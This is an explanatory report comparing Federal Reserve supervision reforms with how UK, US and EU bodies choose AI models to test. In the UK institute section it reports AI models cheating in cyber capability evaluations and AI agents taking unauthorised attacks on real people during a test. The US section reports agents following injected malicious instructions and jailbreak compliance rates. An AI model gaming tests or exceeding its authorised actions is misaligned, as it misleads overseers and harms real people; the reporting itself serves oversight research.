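The October 2025 memo told staff to stop conducting horizontal reviews of large banks, including GSIBs, unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. The Federal Reserve then redesigned the reviews for large banks other than GSIBs.

Since 2026, staff have chosen a smaller group of these banks for each review, based on size, complexity, business model and risk. The questions may differ from bank to bank. If another regulator has already examined the subject, the Federal Reserve uses that work and may leave the bank out of the review. Examiners judge each bank against supervisory expectations, so they can't criticise it merely for falling short of its best peer. Participating banks receive the results in confidence, with comparisons across the group.

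Smaller reviews should produce results sooner and free examiners for banks where the subject matters more. Barr objects that comparing many banks reveals patterns nobody would see at one bank and helps supervisors treat banks consistently.

Uniform coverage also guaranteed every bank a minimum level of review, even if it looked safe. Under the new design, staff must judge a bank's risk before deciding whether to examine it. They would have caught Silicon Valley Bank if they had selected banks with many uninsured deposits, but they would probably have missed it if they had selected banks by their past liquidity ratings. The Federal Reserve could reduce this danger with little extra work by adding a few randomly chosen banks to each group.

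### Fewer staff in Washington

In October 2025 Bowman told the Board's supervision and regulation division that it would shrink by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. That percentage is measured from an authorised headcount of nearly 500, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*, so fewer people would have to leave if some of those posts were vacant. If 450 were filled, for example, the division would lose 100 people, or 22 percent of its staff.

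Bowman hoped to make the cut mostly through retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary buyouts, and she wanted fewer layers of management, Banking Dive reported. The Federal Reserve offered four months of paid leave and another four months' pay to staff who left.

As of January 2026, the plan covered only Board employees in Washington. The Reserve Banks employ the examiners who do most of the daily supervision, so the plan did not mean a 30 percent cut in examiners. Board staff have other jobs, such as setting consistent policy, coordinating horizontal reviews and looking for risks across the whole system. For example, Board surveillance staff flagged Silicon Valley Bank's losses in 2022. Cuts to that group could do disproportionate damage, but the Federal Reserve has not said publicly how it divided the cuts among Board staff.

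Barr said the cuts would slow supervisors down and leave them less able to handle a crisis. He noted that the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade after 2008 to build up its capacity. Former regulators quoted in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* warned that the division might become less efficient. In a November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren asked for staff numbers by division and an account of how the cuts would affect supervision. There seems to be no public reply. Bowman argues that the division can do its essential work with fewer people if it drops minor procedural issues and stops duplicating other agencies' examinations.

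The Federal Reserve does not appear to have published the headcount it reached, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it met its target.

### Monthly reports and five regions

Some of Bowman's later changes resemble what Barr wanted. Examiners' unresolved concerns now go directly to senior officials every month, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Concerns can therefore reach senior officials even when an examiner's manager is hesitant, but this helps only if those officials act on them.

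In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regions would replace the twelve Reserve Bank districts as the units of supervision. One leader will be responsible for all supervision in each region, while examiners will keep their current offices and banks. She planned to start interviewing for the leaders' posts early in 2027. She said committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. That criticism fits Silicon Valley Bank, where the supervisory team and Board officials agreed to postpone the new ratings and nobody was clearly responsible for the delay.

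Bowman's plans for growing banks run counter to Barr's. She said the Board would consider raising its fixed asset-size thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, then adjusting them every five years. She also questioned whether a simple bank should face more demanding supervision merely because it passes $10 billion in assets. She accepted that a bank's activities and risks could also justify moving it between portfolios, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

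Indexing thresholds to economic growth is reasonable for a bank that grows with the economy. But the last increase, in 2018, delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. A higher threshold would be much safer if rapid growth automatically triggered closer supervision, but Bowman has so far described only a general willingness to consider risk.

### Why fewer findings need not mean safer banks

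Findings at large banks also fell in the second half of 2025. A fall in the count alone does not show whether banks are healthier, as the Federal Reserve could claim, or whether examiners have stopped looking for problems, as critics could claim.

The number of new findings depends on three quantities:

new findings = D × q × s,

where D is the number of deficiencies at banks, q is the share that examiners notice and s is the share of those that meet the standard for a finding. Suppose banks have 200 deficiencies, examiners notice 60 percent of them and 80 percent of those qualify. That produces 96 findings. If the stricter standard cuts the last figure to 50 percent, and a smaller staff notices only 55 percent, the number falls to 55 although no bank has become safer. The number would also fall to about 55 if examiners worked exactly as before and banks reduced their deficiencies to 115.

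The number of outstanding findings is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how quickly supervisors close them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets the principles as meant to make findings rarer and get them closed faster, so a lower count partly reflects the policy itself.

The review of old findings began in February 2026, so it cannot explain any of the fall in 2025. The October memo came too late to explain much of it, though examiners may have changed their behaviour earlier because Bowman had been calling for a lighter approach since June.

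Under a new definition that took effect on 16 January 2026, a large bank can keep its "well-managed" status despite one moderately deficient rating. The share of large banks with that status rose between 31 December and 31 January, and the Federal Reserve attributes the increase to the new definition.

The Federal Reserve could separate the two explanations for findings by having examiners judge a sample of old and new cases under both standards, without knowing which period each case came from. It could also publish the numbers of observations and findings together, which would show how many problems had moved from one category to the other.

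## How the UK AI Security Institute chooses models to test, from 2023

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. Companies give it access voluntarily. Unlike bank supervisors, it cannot demand documents from a developer, inspect it or restrict its business. If a test finds a problem, the institute can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot stop the model's release.

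The UK government launched the AI Security Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In an early account of its methods, the institute described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and said its tests could not show that a model was safe (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

### The selection criteria

The institute lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it picked those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities. It estimated this partly from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, because models built with more compute tend to be more capable. It also considered how accessible a model would be. Both openly released models and those kept behind access controls were eligible.

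These criteria roughly resemble a bank supervisor's scores for impact and probability. Training compute gives a rough indication of how much harm a model could help someone do, and accessibility gives a rough indication of how many people could try. But the institute does not appear to have published a formula or threshold for choosing models. It also keeps details of its testing methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results.

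In practice, the AI Security Institute focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks, its staff wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. They admitted that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk" and hoped to find a better way to identify worrying jumps in capability. A model that designs proteins, for example, may need far less training compute than a leading chatbot but could still help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

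The institute gave priority to hazards that could do the most harm, especially where government had special expertise or nobody else was doing the work. It looked at whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could act on its own outside human control. It also studied effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs, and tested safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

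### When to test

By October 2024 the institute was testing some models before release and others afterwards. Staff thought a better approach would be to test at several points in a model's life:

- when a model overtakes the best existing one, even if it is still in training
- when the developer changes a released system significantly, for example by connecting it to web search or letting customers train it further
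- when outsiders find new ways to get more out of a model or to defeat its safeguards.

These occasions would work like a bank supervisor's triggers. However, outsiders cannot see how a model is progressing in training, so testing at that point depends on the developer reporting its progress. The other two occasions require someone to follow models the institute has already tested, which leaves less time for new ones.

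The institute seems to have kept its focus on leading models. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

### What the published tests cover

The table lists the AI Security Institute's main published evaluations of particular models, along with its first set of results, which did not name the models.

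| Published | Developer | Model | Access | Hazard tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not named | Several leading models | After release | Cyber, chemistry, biology, autonomous action, safeguards |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release, with the US institute | Biology, cyber, software development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Before release, with the US institute | Cyber, biology, software development |
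| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, with two earlier models | Before release for Opus 4.5 | Whether the models behave as intended |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | No general public release | Cyber |
| April or May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Not clear | Cyber |
| July 2026 | Z.ai and DeepSeek | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | After release | Cyber |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Not clear; with the US centre | Cyber |
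| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| December 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release for GPT-6.2 | Cyber |

The public record of which models the institute tests is incomplete, because the institute publishes only some of its results and withholds sensitive or proprietary information. It had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, but did not publish a pre-deployment test of a named model until nine months later. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By late October, the institute's blog had no separate evaluation of Fable.

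Up to then, no title or summary on the blog named a model from Google, Meta or xAI as the subject of a test. The institute may still have tested those companies' models. Some posts compare several models at once, and The Indian Express reported in October 2026, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What developers offered

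The table reflects decisions by both the institute and developers. The institute can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and test whatever it likes, but it can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. In both cases the institute chooses which hazards to test for and how, but what it can learn also depends on what the developer provides.

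Anthropic once gave government researchers extensive access to its systems. In September 2025 it said they had received systems at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public and data from its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This was fairly close to the institute's idea of testing throughout a model's life. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the testers found.

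A year later, Anthropic did not provide the institute with its new Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

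Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the agreement but did not list every model it covered. Asked whether it would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

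A gap in the record from autumn 2026 could therefore reflect a choice by the institute, a developer or the US government.

The institute has also extended its coverage by working with the US government. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In July 2026 the UK institute and the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was worse at cyberattacks than the leading closed US models.

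### Budget, staff and computing power

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, up from about two dozen researchers in February 2024. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful AI models.

The government's autumn 2026 Budget included another £120 million for the institute, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The summary doesn't give the period the money covers. If it covers three years and all comes on top of existing funds, it will raise annual spending by about 60 percent.

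Experts are harder to hire than the institute's budget suggests, because AI companies pay much more than the government. Farrell (2026) reports in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute can offer technical experts double ordinary civil service salaries and has a faster way to hire them.

The institute has one hundred technical staff, compared with the seven supervisors who covered RBS when it failed. But besides testing models, the institute's staff build testing software, study how to control AI systems and develop safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

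The institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, though this is a shared public programme rather than part of its own budget. These facilities should help most with research and open-weight models. A closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so even an evaluator with a supercomputer needs the developer's permission to use the model.

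### What one evaluation consumes

In 2024 the institute was developing three levels of testing, so that cheap tests could show where expensive ones were needed:

| Level | Reason for using it | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To look quickly for possible concerns | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | The light tests suggest a relevant rise in capability | Custom attempts to bring out the model's abilities, with some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
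| Elevated | A big jump, or worrying standard results | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

This saves staff time, but if the light tests underestimate a model, nobody runs the deeper tests that would reveal the mistake. The FSA's low probability score for Northern Rock had a similar effect. The institute's staff acknowledged in 2024 that they did not know how reliably a light test could replace a deeper one.

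A test can take much longer to build than a model takes to solve it. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber test as of December 2026, simulates the computer network of a company that produces sensitive research. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

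On these figures, one successful run costs almost nothing compared with the staff time spent building the test. A full evaluation costs more because testers repeat each task, try several approaches and compare models. They must also decide how long to let a model work before counting the attempt as a failure.

That limit matters because a model can often solve harder problems when given more test-time compute, the computing power it uses while working on a task. In 2026 the institute found that raising the usual limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. With a low limit, testers may conclude that a model cannot carry out an attack when it only needed more compute, which a determined criminal could buy.

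Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks, the testers run each task ten times, and each run can use up to $50 of tokens. The tokens for one model then cost at most $10,000. If the testers raise the limit to $500 a run, the maximum becomes $100,000 per model, or $800,000 for eight models. Successful runs may stop early, but failed ones can continue until they reach the limit, so it can cost more to show that a weaker model can't do a task than to show that a stronger one can.

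The institute has released optstop, a tool that stops each test once its results are clear enough. This limits computing costs but not the work of interpreting the results. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model's success may not demonstrate the skill being tested, and someone has to check how the model achieved it.

Security has also become a bigger part of the effort of testing. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. By October the institute had tightened the security of its tests, but this work was not finished.

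### Why so many of the results concern cyberattacks

All six 2026 entries in the table of published tests concern cyber capability or unsanctioned cyberattacks, while the 2024 tests also covered biology and software development. One reason for this narrower focus is that models improved very quickly at cyberattacks.

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the attack without human help. The institute published the results within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, and the government wrote to business leaders about the danger two days later. This was much faster than a Federal Reserve examination, which can take months, though the institute did not have to make Anthropic fix anything.

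The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

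The institute regards these results as a minimum estimate of what the two models can do. The results do not show that either model could defeat a real company's security team, because the simulation had no human defenders and OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. De Zoete said that staff had expected the test to stay useful for much longer. Once every leading model can solve a test, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous, and staff have to build another. Rapid progress in one field can therefore take up more and more of their time.

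Practical reasons may also favour cyber tests. A computer can check whether a model has reached its target in a simulated network. Measuring whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology may require a slow study with human volunteers, and the institute cannot safely ask them to make a real weapon. Officials may also be more reluctant to publish the results of biology tests.

The published record may therefore make cyberattacks look like a larger part of the institute's work than they are. In October 2026 it published two studies of biological AI tools, one of which tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited information. The autumn Budget provided £165 million for a separate AI biosecurity initiative, which could take on some of this work.

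### Should the institute concentrate on the leading models?

The best reason to test the leading models is that they usually show what others will soon be able to do. In July 2026 the institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, the April test of Mythos Preview indicated what open-weight models might be able to do between August and November.

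Testing closed models early also lets the developer strengthen the safeguards before release. Once the institute has built a difficult test for the leading model, it can use the same test on others, as it planned to do with Zero Energy after the OpenAI results.

However, the warning period is shrinking from the six to ten months that separated open and closed models through most of 2025. The institute also measured this gap only for cyber tasks, so a specialised biology model could become dangerous before any leading general model had shown similar capabilities.

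Leading models are a much poorer guide to other developers' safeguards than to their models' capabilities. Two models may be equally good at finding weaknesses in a network, but one company may block most harmful requests while the other blocks few, and the institute could discover this only by testing both. Testing the most capable model is therefore more useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do than for checking whether each company is acting responsibly.

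After an open-weight model is released, users can retrain it to remove safeguards, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. The institute's 2024 criteria included accessibility, which should favour testing such models early, but its clearest published tests of them came after release.

Because the institute depends on cooperation, it can also end up focusing on the wrong companies. A developer that refuses to open its models to the institute may avoid both the work and the risk of an embarrassing result. Careless companies can therefore stay away, as reckless banks can from the PRA's Scale-up Unit. But refusal alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 after years of close cooperation.

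In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified the lack of legal powers to access models as a gap in British safeguards. The MPs wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce safety requirements, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A legal right of access would help most with closed models from companies that do business in Britain but are reluctant to share them. It would help less with foreign open-weight models, which the institute can already download but cannot require the developers to fix.

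## How the US government's AI testing centre chooses developers, from 2024

Like the British institute, the US government's AI testing centre has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model before release, so it tests unreleased models by agreement and public ones on its own initiative.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

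### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with the British institute.

The centre's mandate narrowed when it was renamed in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made it the industry's main contact in the US government and told it to concentrate on demonstrable threats to national security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the focus of the centre's testing agreements. Lutnick also wanted the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems, which gave it a reason to test models whose developers had never invited it. The centre kept testing even though the administration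 was expected to favour faster AI development over safety work, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. That made five developers with publicly announced agreements. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among them.

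NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes agreements that let the centre test a model before the public can use it, test it again after release and do related research.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, but its safeguards block 50 of those. Someone testing only the public version would see ten successes and might think the model fairly harmless. By testing both versions, the centre can learn what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards prevent.

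The agreements also allow classified testing, so government experts can use secret information, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks, to design more realistic tests. But officials cannot publish classified results. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the centre doesn't have to employ an expert in every field.

Developers learn about weaknesses they can choose to fix, and the government learns how capable the models are and how American companies compare with foreign ones.

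A signed agreement does not prove that the centre tested every model a company released. NIST says the agreements "enable" testing, which is much weaker than requiring a company to submit each model or requiring the centre to test it. A company could offer one model and withhold the next, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The centre might also turn down a model because its staff were busy testing another.

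### Testing Chinese models without an invitation

Like the British institute, the centre can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. It can also use a publicly available closed model as an ordinary customer would.

| | With a developer's agreement | Independently |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest test | Before release | After release |
| Who can prevent it | The developer | Nobody, if the model is open-weight |
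| Safeguards | The developer can remove them | Testers have to get around them or retrain the model |
| Main use of the results | The developer can fix problems before release | Users can decide whether to avoid the model |

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre also checked how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

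The centre chose DeepSeek's models because American companies and agencies might use them, and because the administration wanted to know how advanced Chinese AI was. Its joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits the same priorities. The British institute, which focuses on leading models, would have had less reason to choose DeepSeek, whose models trailed the American ones in the centre's tests.

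Safety is a good reason for such tests, apart from national rivalry. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so it can be dangerous even if a closed model is more capable. But an American open-weight model with equally weak safeguards could do just as much harm, so nationality is a poor guide to danger. An administration that wants American companies to win also benefits from publishing a comparison in which the Chinese models do badly. The measurements may still be accurate, but the choice of which models to test reflects policy as well as risk.

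The centre cannot make DeepSeek fix anything, so these tests reduce harm mainly when users act on the results. Congress could require some users to act. A bill introduced in October 2026 would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if they all took place after the first agreements.

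NIST did not list the models or explain how it counted evaluations. If testing one model for cyber, biological and chemical risks counts as three evaluations, 40 evaluations would cover only about 13 models. If one evaluation can include several models, as the DeepSeek study did, the number of models could be well above 40. The figure also doesn't show how the centre divided its time among developers, so one company could account for much of the work.

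Outsiders have seen results for only some of these models, and the centre has since stopped publishing its reports. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The same story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for the number of staff. If each expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for roughly 40 people at most, with nothing left for computing. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Experts borrowed from other agencies would narrow the gap, but nobody outside the government knows by how much.

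Private partners also do some of the work. In October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry test called DualChem, the first from a partnership with the centre that was announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test's 600 questions concern knowledge with both useful and harmful applications. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

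A test like this can cover many developers with little staff time, much as the PRA's software covers credit unions. The centre's staff could then concentrate on the models with worrying results. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the centre would need to check Scale's work.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

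### The June 2026 order and the National Security Agency

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 alarmed officials who had until then favoured a hands-off approach. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, but the final order cut this to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

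The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which can happen long before a public release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, then expanded access to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Under the new framework, the government could have tested Mythos before any of them received it.

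The order gives the main choice to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. After consulting other officials, the director decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered", using a threshold set through a classified testing process. NIST's director is only consulted on the design of the process and threshold. The order does not name CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the reviews may build on the centre's existing work.

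David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). This would save reviewers a lot of time. But several small improvements can add up to a large one, so officials would need to compare each version with a fixed threshold as well as with the previous version. A model that is dangerous mainly because of its biological capabilities might never qualify, though the centre could still test it under its own agreements.

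The framework also relies on the developer to come forward. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, but it does not have to.

Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell how the centre and the NSA would share the work.

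### Closer control by the White House

Two directors left the centre in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job in April after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

Around April, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, two former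 officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The group has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

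Kratsios and Cairncross are not among the Force's four leaders, so the centre may now have to satisfy two groups close to the president as well as the Commerce Department. By early December the Force was discussing the White House accord with the companies that had signed it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these changes appears to have given the centre a legal right to see a model, but the Force's recommendations could still change the centre's role.

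### Would compulsory testing work better?

One advantage of voluntary agreements is that the government could make them with five major developers without waiting for Congress, and renegotiate them when its priorities changed. Developers also provide unreleased models with their safeguards removed. A law could force them to hand over the same models, but it could not easily make their engineers volunteer what they know about a model's weaknesses. Companies may be more open when a bad test result leads to advice rather than a ban.

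Careless companies can stay away, as they can from the British institute, but this seems to have been a smaller problem than one might expect, because most of the best-known American developers signed. Signing is voluntary, but companies may feel some pressure to do so. According to Mondaq's analysis, the June order is meant to achieve much the same result as compulsory approval. But companies that sign can still choose which models to offer, and newer developers may not sign at all.

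The Decoder reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had called for the centre's testing to be compulsory for the most powerful models. This is some evidence that a leading developer thinks it could accept such a rule. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want one, since it already takes part and the rule would require its rivals to do the same.

Political direction is harder to assess. Critics of the move towards the White House worry that officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but this is weak reassurance because the centre has stopped publishing its reports.

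The lack of publication therefore seems the most serious of these problems, and part of it would be easy to fix. The centre could publish the name of each released model it tested, the date of the test and the type of risk it examined, without revealing how to carry out an attack. Outsiders could then see which developers it had neglected, even if they could not check the results.

Compulsory testing would not necessarily fix this. In November 2026 Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Democrat and a Republican in the House, introduced a bill that would make developers give the NSA access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If, for example, ten models arrived in one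 quarter and reviewers had time for only six, the other four could be released without a completed review, as they could under a voluntary scheme.

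## AI regulators with legal powers and the use of outside auditors, 2025 to 2026

The British and American testing centres need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model, but the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, examine the models and fine companies that refuse. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies often build them into their own products.

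### Which models the law covers

These rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

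The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would pass. The Commission can also give a smaller model this status, for example because it has many users.

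Like the ECB's €30 billion test, the threshold roughly measures how much harm is possible. It does not measure how careful the developer is or determine who gets examined, so a company could have several models above the threshold and never be contacted by an investigator.

### How the AI Office can choose a case

The AI Office has four main powers:

| Power | When it applies | What it can achieve |
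|---|---|---|
| Information request | To check whether a company follows the rules | Documents and other necessary information |
| Evaluation | The information is insufficient, or a model may pose a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
| Request for measures | A company breaks the rules, or an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | Fixes, limits on sale or withdrawal from the market |
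| Fine | A company breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover for companies that refuse information or access, but artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same 3 percent maximum as for other violations.

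The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its own tests and safeguards before demanding access, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model.

A panel of 60 independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority of its members agree. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a third of the members can also back a request for information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse to send it.

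These alerts are one of several triggers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a public complaints tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

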